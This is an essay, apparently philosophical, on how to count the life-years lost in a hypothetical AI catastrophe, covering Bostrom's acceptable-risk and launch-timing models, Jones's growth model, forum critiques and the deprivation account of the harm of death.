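The gap between catastrophe and success is 1,400 years in either column. The mistake is to combine the gain of 1,360 years from one column with the loss of 1,400 from the other, which is easy to miss because each figure is correct by itself.

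Preventing a catastrophe spares each person in the example a loss of 1,400 years, so a one-point cut in the risk is worth 14 years per person. An advocate of safety research might add the 1,360 extra years that AI brings as a separate benefit, but the 1,400 years already include them. Counting them twice gives a total of 2,760 years, more than anyone in the example can expect, and makes the one-point cut seem to be worth 27.6 years per person.

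The same mistake can also make AI look worse than it is. A supporter of the ban might weigh a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1,360 years against a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,400, and put the net benefit of building at 1,084 years. The right answer is 1,220, which is the 1,260 years expected with building minus the 40 expected without it. The error doesn't change the decision at a 10 per cent risk, but it can at higher risks. Building stops being worthwhile above a 49 per cent risk with the mixed figures, but only above 97 per cent when either column is used consistently.

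The analyst can quickly catch the mistake by going back to total years under each option. If the difference between two options changes, she has mixed her starting points.

### How much risk a longer life could justify

The 97 per cent figure is Bostrom's. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately gives people more years on average than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

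where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That holds whenever *x* is below 97.1 per cent. If success means only 60 years, the limit falls to 33.3 per cent. He also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If each year after a successful launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the limits rise to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

Anyone unsure how long people would live if AI succeeded can use an average in the same formula. A 10 per cent chance of the 1,400-year life gives an average of 176 years and a limit of 77 per cent. Discounting lowers the limit further than this averaging does. At 3 per cent a year, the limit for the 1,400-year life drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

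Bostrom writes in his conclusion that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", although he heads his tables of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk", which sounds like a recommendation. Replying to a critic on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it is worth examining because it may be one part of a more plausible view.

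A limit of 97 per cent shows only that, below that risk, launching immediately gives living people more years on average than never launching. It doesn't show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and launching in ten years might be much better than either option. The calculation also assumes that such a gamble should be judged by its average outcome, though the same standard would favour killing 97 per cent of people for certain to benefit the other 3 per cent.

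In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) finds much lower limits in a model where AI makes people richer as well as longer-lived. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people die at a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but adopting it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. Jones calculates the largest risk that a planner would accept. The answer depends on a number called gamma, which is higher when extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer.

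| What AI brings if it goes well | Largest acceptable risk, gamma = 2 | Largest acceptable risk, gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that people who already live well gain little from more consumption, while a lower death rate is "in the same units" as that risk because both change the chance of being alive.

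A short calculation accounts for most of the 29 per cent. His planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year before allowing for deaths, after an adjustment for births. The death rate adds another 1 per cent without AI and half a per cent with it, so AI lowers the total from 2 per cent to 1.5. A constant stream of benefits is worth one divided by the discount rate, so the lower rate makes it worth a third more. That gain justifies a risk of up to one in four, because a three-quarters chance of four-thirds of the original value is worth the same as the original. Economic growth accounts for the remaining few percentage points.

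The planner in this model also counts people who are not yet born, so its limits on acceptable risk do not strictly apply to a question about the living. Still, they help explain why Bostrom's limits are so high. In another example, Jones leaves out discounting and doubles life expectancy, which makes the acceptable risk 50 per cent. Bostrom's formula also gives 50 per cent for a doubled lifespan. His limit rises to 97 per cent when he multiplies life expectancy by 35 instead of two.

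Jones gives two reasons to be cautious about his limits. His planner treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and many people feel extinction is worse. He also leaves out safety work, and says it may be best to hold AI back until its risk can fall no further.

### How long to wait

Waiting has a cost even for someone who counts only the living, because some of them die before the launch. Bostrom's timing model sets that cost against the benefit of a safer launch. If people launch after *t* years, their average remaining life is

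(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful one, *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if people launched today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. This works like the earlier formula for a delayed treatment, but it multiplies the years after the launch by the chance that the launch goes well. The average is highest when

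*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the figure inside the square brackets is one or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by 5 per cent of its current level each year, so that it falls to 47.5 per cent after one year. Then *r* is −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. With *m*₀ at 1 in 40 and *m*₁ at 1 in 1,400, the formula gives a wait of 8.8 years. By then the risk has fallen to 32 per cent, and the benefit of another year's safety work no longer makes up for the deaths during that year.

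If success would give people another 60 years on average, *m*₁ is 1 in 60 and the best wait is 29.7 years. In this case, people who die waiting miss only a modest extension of life, so it makes sense to wait until the risk has fallen to 11 per cent. Launching immediately would give people 30 years on average, less than the 40 they would have if nobody ever launched. Waiting 29.7 years would give them 46.

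| Risk if launched today | Best wait if success means 1,400 years | If it means 117 years | If it means 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | None | None | 12 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years | 30 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 26 years | 39 years |

All these waits assume that the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. The middle column uses the doubled lifespan that Amodei forecast. Even this smaller gain in lifespan adds seven or eight years to the best wait at the two higher risks.

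The waits in the table come directly from the formula because Bostrom's own table contains a small error. A commenter on Bostrom's forum version rebuilt the model and found that a starting risk of 95 per cent, falling by 1 per cent a year, should give a wait of about 31.4 years. The published figure is 14.3, which is the correct wait for a starting risk of 80 per cent.

A more serious weakness is the yearly hazard of 1 in 40, which overstates how many people would die during the wait. At the real death rate of about 0.76 per cent a year, and if success brings 1,400 years of life, the best wait for a starting risk of 50 per cent rises from 9 years to 28. Twenty-eight years is an overestimate, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But a rate of 1.2 per cent, a reasonable guess for two decades from now, still gives a wait of 20 years, so at least in this case, a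 realistic death rate roughly doubles the wait.

It can also reverse a decision about a short delay. Suppose the safety research in the foundation's example delayed AI by a year and cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent. At a hazard of 1 in 40, the delay would lower average remaining life from 1,260 years to about 1,244, so it would not be worthwhile. At the real death rate, the delay would raise the average to about 1,265.

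The best launch date also differs from person to person. If death rates rise with age as they do in rich countries, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, and success brings 1,400 years of life, a 20-year-old does best with a launch in about 35 years and a 75-year-old with one within three. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. He adds that a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose from a gamble than people who are comfortable.

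He doubts, though, that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers can only study weaker systems until advanced AI exists and they can test it directly. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after the system is ready, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk is 50 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26 per cent.

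1.3 years recurs throughout his results because it is the combined length of the two periods of rapid progress. The model therefore shows that a pause should last as long as it keeps bringing rapid progress, but the length of that time is an assumption.

In the same framework, he finds that people should often move quickly to the point where the pause begins. If advanced AI is ten years away, its risk is now 50 per cent and early safety work cuts that by 5 per cent a year, the best plan is to reach the capability immediately and then wait 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on an expected burst of safety progress at the end, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

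People don't have to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom also models a series of imperfect safety tests, in which a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. The best plan is then to launch after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk.

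### The dispute over delay

Counting only people now alive doesn't settle whether to hurry. Bostrom thinks long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace, since a short delay is enough if safety improves quickly and waiting achieves little if it barely improves. Some of his readers accept the model and still want a long pause. A commenter on the forum version puts the risk of ruin well above 50 per cent and points out that, at that level, Bostrom's own analysis supports a delay of several years.

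The comparison also depends on which options are considered. Another commenter objected that the paper treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, instead of estimating how likely it is over the next few decades. If ordinary research could end ageing by 2060, a ban on advanced AI would not limit everyone to 40 more years. A third suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, as a gamble on a longer life that doesn't endanger anyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a slower approach to AI. But he said that longevity research had moved slowly so far, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though he sees a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough to be revived.

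Bostrom is more worried about how a pause would work in practice. He warns that governments might exempt military projects and push the work into secret programmes, that computer hardware might keep improving so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends, and that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He prefers a late pause by a developer that is ahead of its competitors, since it would end by itself when they caught up. He admits that such leads last a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the waits that come out best in his models. If two countries are level, he suggests that they agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

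Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the forum discussion, which was that living people care about more than how long they live. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He thought the comparison with risky surgery left out the patient's wishes and gave the decision to a planner. He also expected people to quote the paper's slogans in support of acceleration and ignore its qualifications. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He replied that the surgery patient would presumably decide, and that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who ought to make it.

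Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument is reasonable for affection between living people, but it doesn't cover a wish that humanity continue after all of them have died.

Even a weak wish of that kind makes the acceptable wait much longer. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who cares only about her own years does best to wait eight months, which gives her a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If she gives up a tenth of that, she can wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. Across all the risks and rates of progress in the original table, the wait was at least four years, and often between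 10 and 20.

The sacrifice allows such a long delay because average lifespan changes slowly around the best date. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, people can expect 774 years with a 9-year wait, 694 with a 22-year wait and 700 with an immediate launch. Someone who cares only about her own expected years should therefore be almost indifferent between launching today at a 50 per cent risk and launching in 22 years at 16 per cent. She would favour the later date if she also cared enough about humanity's survival to give up six expected years.

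Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks most people care strongly about humanity's future. He likened the paper's stance to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive, and argued that earlier generations would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality if they had adopted it. The formula supports this last point, since for people with 40 years left, a one-in-a-thousand chance of living 1,400 years would justify an extinction risk of about 3 per cent.

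Another commenter answered that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, citing falling birth rates, political arguments that are mostly about people now alive, and a survey in which respondents did not at first regard extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for present citizens. All this is good evidence that most people don't weigh future generations equally with themselves, but weak evidence that they wouldn't give up even a tenth of a very long life to keep humanity going.

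In a harsher reply to the paper, Haggstrom calls its position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so his objection partly concerns the interests of the living. He grants that Bostrom is open about leaving out future generations, but thinks this gives Bostrom an easy way to disown the conclusions. He wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing this analysis before one that includes future people.

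Haggstrom also points to cases in which the model favours an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk. In the simplest timing model, these arise only when safety work achieves nothing, so waiting can't help. He makes a stronger point about whose wishes count. Someone could defend a quick launch by claiming that people misunderstand their own interests and would want the gamble if they thought clearly. Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and says he could accept some kinds of it but not the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone.

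Much of this disagreement is about facts. If the calculation uses people's actual death rate and the risk from AI is well above 10 per cent, waiting a decade or more can be worthwhile even for people who care only about their own years. If the risk is low, or if safety research would advance rapidly only once the system is finished, moving quickly is better by the same calculation. Consent is a separate issue, because a higher average lifespan does not give anyone the right to take the risk on other people's behalf.

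### Choosing without measuring the harm

A decision depends only on the differences between outcomes. Adding 1,000 years to every outcome in the example would give 1,000 for catastrophe, 1,040 for no AI and 2,400 for success, but wouldn't change the best option in any comparison above. The method can therefore show which option is better, and by how much, without measuring how badly off anyone is in any outcome.

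This approach becomes a problem once the decision has been made. Suppose an AI system kills a million people in one city, and a public inquiry has to say what they lost. The average victim lost 40 years compared with a ban, and 1,400 compared with a safer design that succeeded. Both answers are correct, but the inquiry has no pending decision to determine which one to use.

If the comparison used only the options that the developer actually considered, a careless developer could be counted as doing less harm. Suppose one company considers a safer design and rejects it, while another never thinks of making its system safer and debates only whether to cancel the project. If both systems then kill the same million people, the first company would be counted as taking 1,400 years from each victim and the second only 40. The second company may deserve a different kind of blame, but its victims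 had the same lives ahead of them.

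## Whether a longer life that never became available can be lost

A public inquiry into an AI disaster has no decision to make about the victims, so it needs another way to describe what they lost. People who die before anyone has a treatment for ageing never had the chance to live 1,400 years. Philosophers who agree that death is bad because of what people lose by dying disagree about whether they can lose a longer life that was never available to them.

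### What the deprivation account needs to know

The deprivation account might count as the received view of why death is bad for the person who dies, according to Bradley (2020), in *How Bad Is Death?*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives a precise version. A person's lifetime welfare is the balance of everything good and bad for her over her whole life, and an event is bad for her to the extent that it makes this balance lower than it would otherwise have been. For a death, that comes to

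harm = value of the life she would have had without this death − value of the life she had

In the encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25. Her death was a serious loss to her if she would otherwise have had 25 good years and then five bad ones, but it was good for her on balance if she would have had 25 wretched years and then five decent ones. Her life up to 25 and the way she died are the same in both versions. Whether her death was bad for her therefore depends on what years that never happened would have been like, which an autopsy could not reveal.

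The years before a death are part of both lives in the formula, so they cancel out. As Bradley notes, the account therefore implies no necessary connection between how bad a death is and how good the earlier life was.

On this account, the loss depends on what would have happened, which is narrower than what could have happened. In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel observed that anyone can imagine a person's life going on indefinitely, and suggested that death might therefore cut off a future with no fixed end. Jeff McMahan objected in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) that people can just as easily imagine futures nobody would want, so imagination gives no reason to compare a death with a good future instead of a bad one. Counting merely possible futures would also make every death an enormous loss. A man killed by a bus in 1950 would have lost 1,400 years or more, and an AI catastrophe would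 be no worse for each victim than a traffic accident.

Epicurus thought that death harms nobody, because the person who would suffer the harm no longer exists. Anyone who agrees with him will reject every figure for years lost as a measure of harm to the victims. McMahan thinks Epicurus was wrong, but says Epicureans can accept that living on would have been good for someone, and that her death prevented this good, without accepting that the death was bad for her. They could then count the years that a catastrophe prevented, and would still have to choose between 40 and 1,400.

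### Which life the victims would have had

In a later introduction to the subject, McMahan describes the harm of your death as the difference in goodness between the life you lead and the longer one you would have led "had you continued living". That phrase doesn't specify which longer life to use in the comparison, and a person could usually have continued living in more than one way.

Suppose a misaligned AI kills a woman of 20 and a man of 80 in a rich country. At present death rates, she had about 60 years left and he had about ten. They might have survived if the AI had been aligned, if nobody had ever built it, or if it had come later.

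| What happens instead | Years left for the woman of 20 | Years left for the man of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is aligned and cures ageing at once | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| The AI is aligned and its treatment takes ten years | about 1,400 | about 640 |
| An aligned AI arrives 30 years later and cures ageing at once | nearly 1,400 | about 10 |
| Nobody ever builds advanced AI | about 60 | about 10 |
| The same misaligned AI arrives 30 years later | about 30 | about 10 |

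The figure of 640 years uses the earlier death rates for old age, which give the man a 45 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year wait. He has almost no chance of surviving 30 years, so if an aligned AI took that long to arrive, she could expect nearly its full benefit and he could expect almost none. By dying now, the woman loses six times as many years as the man if nobody builds advanced AI, but the same number if an aligned AI would have cured ageing at once.

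Philosophers often approach such questions through possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. In Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's analysis, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the possible world most like ours in which the supposed change occurs. Ben Bradley defends a version of the deprivation account that measures the harm of a death by comparing the victim's actual life with her life in the most similar world where that death doesn't happen.

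The nearest world in which the woman and the man survive that day might not contain an aligned AI, since a much smaller change could have saved them. For example, an engineer might notice something odd a week before the release, and the company might spend six months on a repair that hides the fault without removing it, so that everyone dies six months later instead. If that is the nearest world, each victim lost six months of life, whether they were 20 or 80.

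McMahan describes a case with the same structure. During the charge of the Light Brigade, a soldier named Ivan shoots and kills a young cavalry officer. If Ivan's bullet had only grazed him, another soldier, Boris, would have killed him seconds later. The nearest world in which Ivan fails may well be one in which Boris succeeds, which seems to imply, implausibly, that the officer lost only a few seconds of life.

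But a second cause of death sometimes seems to make the loss smaller. In another of McMahan's cases, a bus kills two men of about 30, Joe and Schmoe. Schmoe was healthy, but Joe's autopsy finds a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. Someone who knew about the disease and could save only one of them would have good reason to choose Schmoe, because he had more to lose.

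McMahan explains the difference by asking what would have happened without the whole chain of causes that led to a death, rather than without only the last cause. The causes of the officer's death go back through the battle to the Crimean War, and without the war Boris would not have been aiming at him either. Joe's disease had nothing to do with the bus, so he would still have had it without the causes of the accident, and he lost at most two months of life by being hit.

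This rule gives sensible answers in several AI cases. It removes the botched repair along with the original fault. It also removes a rival company whose AI has the same flaw and is six months behind, provided both companies were in the same race. It would not remove a natural pandemic that was about to kill everyone, just as it does not remove Joe's disease, so the AI's victims would have lost only the months before the pandemic reached them.

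The rule is much less helpful in deciding what remains once the chain is removed. If the chain includes the race to build superintelligence, removing it probably leaves a world without superintelligence, at least for a long time. The woman then lost about 60 years and the man about ten. But McMahan leaves background conditions in place, even ones the death required, such as the oxygen that Ivan breathed. A supporter of the longer baseline could say that building the AI was only a background condition and that the fault in its goals caused the deaths. Without that fault, the AI would work and both victims might live for centuries.

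McMahan admits in a footnote that he has no analysis of the difference between a cause and a condition and relies on intuition. Intuition is enough to classify oxygen as a condition, but it is a poor way to choose between counting 60 lost years and counting 1,400. Still, building a machine that might kill everyone seems more like starting a war than like breathing, so his rule probably favours the shorter baseline.

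In another footnote, McMahan directly rules out counting the longer lifespan. He says that a man who dies of a heart attack in extreme old age loses little, because some other weakness of an old body would soon have killed him. He sets aside worlds in which ageing stops or reverses because they are too unlike ours to show what would have happened. That was reasonable in 1988, but how unlike ours such a world is depends on our technology, and a world that already has an AI able to kill everyone may be quite similar to one with a treatment for ageing.

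Some philosophers think the purpose of a question determines which possible world counts as nearest, so more than one answer can be correct. Bradley's version of the account allows for this. A regulator who wants to know how much a company harmed the public by skipping safety tests will compare the catastrophe with a release that went well, and may find that the woman of 20 lost 1,400 years. Diplomats who want to know how much harm the collapse of a treaty did will compare the catastrophe with a world without advanced AI, and find that she lost 60 years.

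McMahan accepts this for practical decisions. Doctors who can stop a haemorrhage in a man dying of cancer should ask what his next few days would be like, while his family may grieve for the decades he would have had without cancer. But McMahan also wants one overall verdict on each death, because he thinks people need it to know how much pity is appropriate.

The context view seems the most plausible of these answers. It fits the way people talk about such cases and explains why both 40 and 1,400 years can seem obviously right to the people who use those figures. It also means that "each victim lost 1,400 years" is incomplete until we add what would have prevented the catastrophe.

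Choosing the context may still leave several possible futures. McMahan suggests that if the past and the laws of nature don't settle which would have followed, each good the victim might have had should count in proportion to its probability. Suppose that without the catastrophe there was a 10 per cent chance of a treatment in ten years and a 90 per cent chance that lifespans would stay as they are. The woman then lost about 194 years and the man about 73. The chance of treatment triples her loss but multiplies his by seven, because he had so little ordinary life left.

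### Missing an extraordinary good

Even if a victim would otherwise have lived for centuries, missing out on those centuries may not have been a misfortune. People often miss out on wonderful things without being harmed. Someone of ordinary intelligence might have had a far better life as a genius, but few people would say that her lack of genius has harmed her. The plain deprivation account seems to imply that it has.

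Kai Draper gives the example of a man who clears out his attic and doesn't find Aladdin's lamp. The man is far worse off than if he had found it, but he has suffered no misfortune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Draper holds that such cases are harmless because the good that the person missed was so improbable.

Nagel had raised a similar worry in 1970, and called it the most serious difficulty with the view that death is always an evil. He asked how possible something has to be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Keats died in his twenties and Tolstoy at 82, and most people find only Keats's death tragic. Nagel agrees that Keats lost more, but says this doesn't show that Tolstoy lost little. It might be terrible to die at 82, or even at 806. But a limit shared by a whole species may not be a misfortune for its members, just as blindness isn't one for moles.

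Nagel doesn't fully settle whether people can lose a longer life that was never available to them. Viewed from outside, human beings cannot live much longer than a hundred years, but a person's future seems open-ended from the inside, and Nagel finds this hard to dismiss. The fact that everyone will die within a few decades doesn't show that living longer wouldn't be good.

The comparison with moles is not much use when the limit may be about to change. If people started living for 1,400 years, a death at 82 would soon look as sad as a death in infancy does now. McMahan also rejects the related idea of judging a death against the normal lifespan in the victim's society, because it seems to imply that death can't be bad for anyone who has already passed that age. On that view, in a country with a normal lifespan of 79, a man of 80 with ten good years ahead of him would lose nothing by dying.

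Deprivationists can answer the lamp example better by separating the size of a loss from the feelings it calls for. McMahan imagines someone who badly wants to travel to distant parts of the universe. This person misses something well worth having, but nobody pities him, because pity depends on what people can reasonably expect from a human life. A victim of an AI catastrophe could likewise lose centuries of life, even if it would be strange to mourn them.

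This reply keeps the arithmetic valid but makes the result somewhat less useful. People count lost years partly to decide how much a disaster should trouble them. If grief and pity should depend on what it was reasonable to expect, a figure of 1,400 years is a poor guide to how much of either to feel.

The same separation helps to explain why it still seems worse to die at 20 than at 80, even if both victims lost 1,400 years. The man has had four times as much life as the woman. When nearly everyone's possible losses are huge, McMahan thinks it reasonable to compare how much people got out of life, instead of how much more they might have had. That makes the woman the more unfortunate of the two, as most people would expect. (A population used to living for 1,400 years would probably think that both of them had died in childhood.)

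Draper's argument is much weaker if the longer life was likely. Suppose a disease killed everyone who caught it until a new cure recently succeeded in trials. A woman with the disease is due to receive the cure on Monday, but a car kills her on Saturday. She surely lost decades, even though earlier patients had only months to live and hardly anyone has benefited from the cure yet. Unlike the man in his attic, she had good reason to expect the years she missed.

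McMahan gives an example that may seem to point the other way. Faust and Fred are old men who have had equally long and good lives. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an 18-year-old, with no later ill effects, and on his first day of being young again a bus kills them both. McMahan says that Faust's death was the more tragic event, since it deprived him of a second youth. But he considers the two men equally unfortunate overall, because Fred was also unlucky never to have had any elixir.

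People who die before a treatment for ageing exists are like Fred, while a baseline of 1,400 years seems to treat them all like Faust. But if Mephistopheles had been going to bring Fred the elixir the next morning, the bus deprived Fred of a second youth too. On the deprivation account, Fred can lose those extra years without having drunk the elixir, as long as he would have received it had he lived.

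Probability may not explain every case. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You almost had the money, yet it is odd to say that the other person's death harmed you, though some readers will think it did. The encyclopedia suggests that importance might matter as well, so that lacking something harms people only if it was important for them to have it. By that test, blindness is a harm, but a lack of riches may not be. It is hard to say whether missing out on extra centuries would count as a harm, because staying alive matters about as much as anything can, but nobody has ever needed to live for six hundred years.

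Nagel doesn't specify how likely a possibility must be for missing it to count as a loss, and any cut-off would have odd results. If missing the long life counted only when that life was more likely than not, a rise in its probability from 49 to 51 per cent would increase a typical victim's loss from 40 years to 1,400. Weighting the long life by its probability avoids this jump. If a thief steals a lottery ticket before the draw, the owner can fairly claim what the chance of winning was worth, but not the jackpot. Victims of an AI catastrophe would be in a similar position, except that the draw would never take place.

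### Taking 40 years and failing to give 1,360

Of the 1,400 years in the longer baseline, a typical victim was going to live about 40 anyway, and the AI that killed her took those from her. She would have had the other 1,360 only if somebody had given them to her by building aligned AI. Many people think it is worse to take something from a person than to fail to give her something equally valuable. If they are right, the 40 and the 1,360 can't simply be added together.

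The distinction came up in an argument about Bostrom's simplest model, in which launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. A footnote adds that this risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter on the forum version thought the footnote undermined much of the paper.

The commenter compared a gamble with a massacre. In the gamble, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years. In the massacre, somebody kills 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent can live another 1,400 years. Both give people 42 more years on average, compared with 40 now, so both count as improvements under the model. But the commenter expected almost everyone to find the massacre reprehensible.

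The critic then argued that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations. People who survived the massacre could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave no survivors. The critic concluded that someone should support the gamble only if her motives are purely selfish or she would also support the massacre.

Changing the details of the massacre makes little difference. A lottery could choose the survivors if it seems unfair that some people are safe, and it could choose whole groups of relatives and friends if it seems cruel to split up families. The massacre would still be horrible, and the critic would still consider the gamble worse.

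Bostrom replied that the model shows only how a launch affects life expectancy. It leaves out how lifespans are distributed, and it was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also said there may be reasons to regard killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were exactly parallel. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance still leaves people with very unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

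The critic admitted overlooking unequal outcomes but didn't think they justified the gamble. Bostrom's more complicated models have the same problem at lower percentages. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best time to launch under his timing model comes while the risk is still 32 per cent. In the critic's terms, that is like killing a third of humanity so that the rest can live longer, and people have often killed many others to prosper.

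This is a strong objection to judging a launch by average years alone, but a less convincing explanation of what would be wrong with the launch. Patients can sensibly accept an operation that might kill them, yet they would object to a hospital that killed some of them to treat the rest. Choosing the victims at random makes the massacre more like the gamble, since everyone then has the same chance of surviving either. But the massacre would still be intentional killing, whereas someone who takes the gamble hopes that nobody will die.

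Bostrom's remark about killing and allowing progress is also a problem for counting 1,400 lost years. If killing people is morally different from letting something happen to them, then taking years away from them is presumably also different from failing to provide those years. The 1,360 years that aligned AI might have added should then count for less than the 40 years of present life expectancy.

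Suppose that a year which somebody fails to provide counts for a fraction *w* of a year which somebody takes. The loss to a typical victim is then 40 + 1,360*w*. A launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone takes 40 years from each person if it fails and provides 1,360 if it succeeds, so it comes out ahead of never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,360*w* > 40*x*

| Weight on a year not provided (*w*) | Weighted years lost per victim | Highest risk at which launching comes out ahead |
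|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 176 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 54 | 25% |
| 0 | 40 | 0% |

A weight of one-tenth has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of the longer life, though the reasons for them are unrelated. Someone who accepts both has to apply both, which reduces the loss to about 54 years.

The extra years also have to be given the same weight in every argument. A campaigner who counts all 1,400 years as lost in an AI catastrophe can't ignore 1,360 of them when estimating what people would lose under a permanent ban. Supporters of a rapid launch are tempted to do the opposite, counting the extra years in full as a benefit but leaving them out of the damage if the launch fails.

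A good objection to discounting the extra years when measuring a victim's loss is that a killer can take years that someone else would have provided. Suppose a man murders his aunt the day before a surgeon was going to cure her of a fatal illness. He never owed her a cure, but he still took the years it would have given her, as well as the few weeks she had left without it. Similarly, a careless company would take the extra years from its victims if its AI killed everyone a month before a rival released a safe one. If no rival was going to succeed, the company took 40 years from each victim and failed to provide the rest, which it may have had no duty to provide. So the distinction between taking years and failing to provide them affects how much blame the company deserves more than how much life the victims missed.

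### Whether ageing counts as a risk

In another online discussion of AI risk, a commenter argued that most people don't think of ageing as a risk, though they do think that way about something that might kill them and everyone they know. The commenter called this a fact about people's fundamental values, which philosophical argument couldn't correct. Another participant saw no difference, since ageing will also kill him, his friends and his relatives. If most people don't see ageing as a threat, then using a baseline of 1,400 years means counting the extra years as lost even though most people don't mind missing them.

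Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to examine attitudes like this. It applies when people think it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction. If they think a change in the other direction would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best available, and they ought to be able to explain why. If they can't, they may be showing status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way.

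Suppose people started ageing faster, so that a typical person had 30 years left instead of 40. Almost everyone would consider that a disaster. Someone who thinks it is no loss to miss ten extra years then has to explain why 40 is special. This argument doesn't fit their view perfectly, since they may think only that they can do without a longer life, not that it would be bad. But it is still strange to care so much about having ten years fewer than 40 and not at all about having ten years more.

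She might explain this by saying that people plan their education, families and pensions around a life of roughly 80 years, so losing ten years ruins plans in a way that failing to gain ten does not. Or she might agree with the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that premature death is a misfortune but that people could not keep their present characters and stay meaningfully attached to life for ever.

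Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test, which helps to separate an attachment to existing plans from a real preference for the present level. A version for lifespans might suppose that a pollutant is about to make everyone age twice as fast, and doctors find a treatment that exactly cancels its effect. Years later the pollutant disappears, and people who keep taking the treatment can expect to live to about 150. It is hard to imagine many of them stopping the treatment to return to a life expectancy of 80. If stopping would be a mistake, it is hard to argue that people who never get the longer life lose nothing.

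The test therefore makes it difficult to say that people lose nothing by ageing. It doesn't show that ageing is as bad as killing, because someone can consistently think ageing is a great evil and killing is worse, since a killer also wrongs the victim. It is also a poor guide to very long lives, because we can infer little about how much someone would value a thousandth year from their preference for 50 years over 40.

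### Consequences for the baseline

Suppose that only a permanent ban on advanced AI could have prevented the catastrophe. Under that ban, none of the victims would have lived for centuries, so an argument about how good such a long life would be can't raise the number of years they lost.

If better safety work would have prevented the deaths, the longer life should be counted to the extent that it was likely. Draper's lamp is a reason to leave out a one-in-a-million chance of living for centuries, but not a one-in-three chance, even though no one has ever lived that long. The man of 80 needs his own estimate, since a treatment that would probably have reached the woman might have come too late for him.

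The difference between taking years and failing to provide them is a reason to publish two figures. If AI killed everyone alive at once, it would take about 330 billion life-years that people would otherwise have had under present mortality. Those people would also miss up to 11.2 trillion more that a successful AI might have given them. Readers can add the second figure to the first at whatever weight they think it deserves, including full weight.
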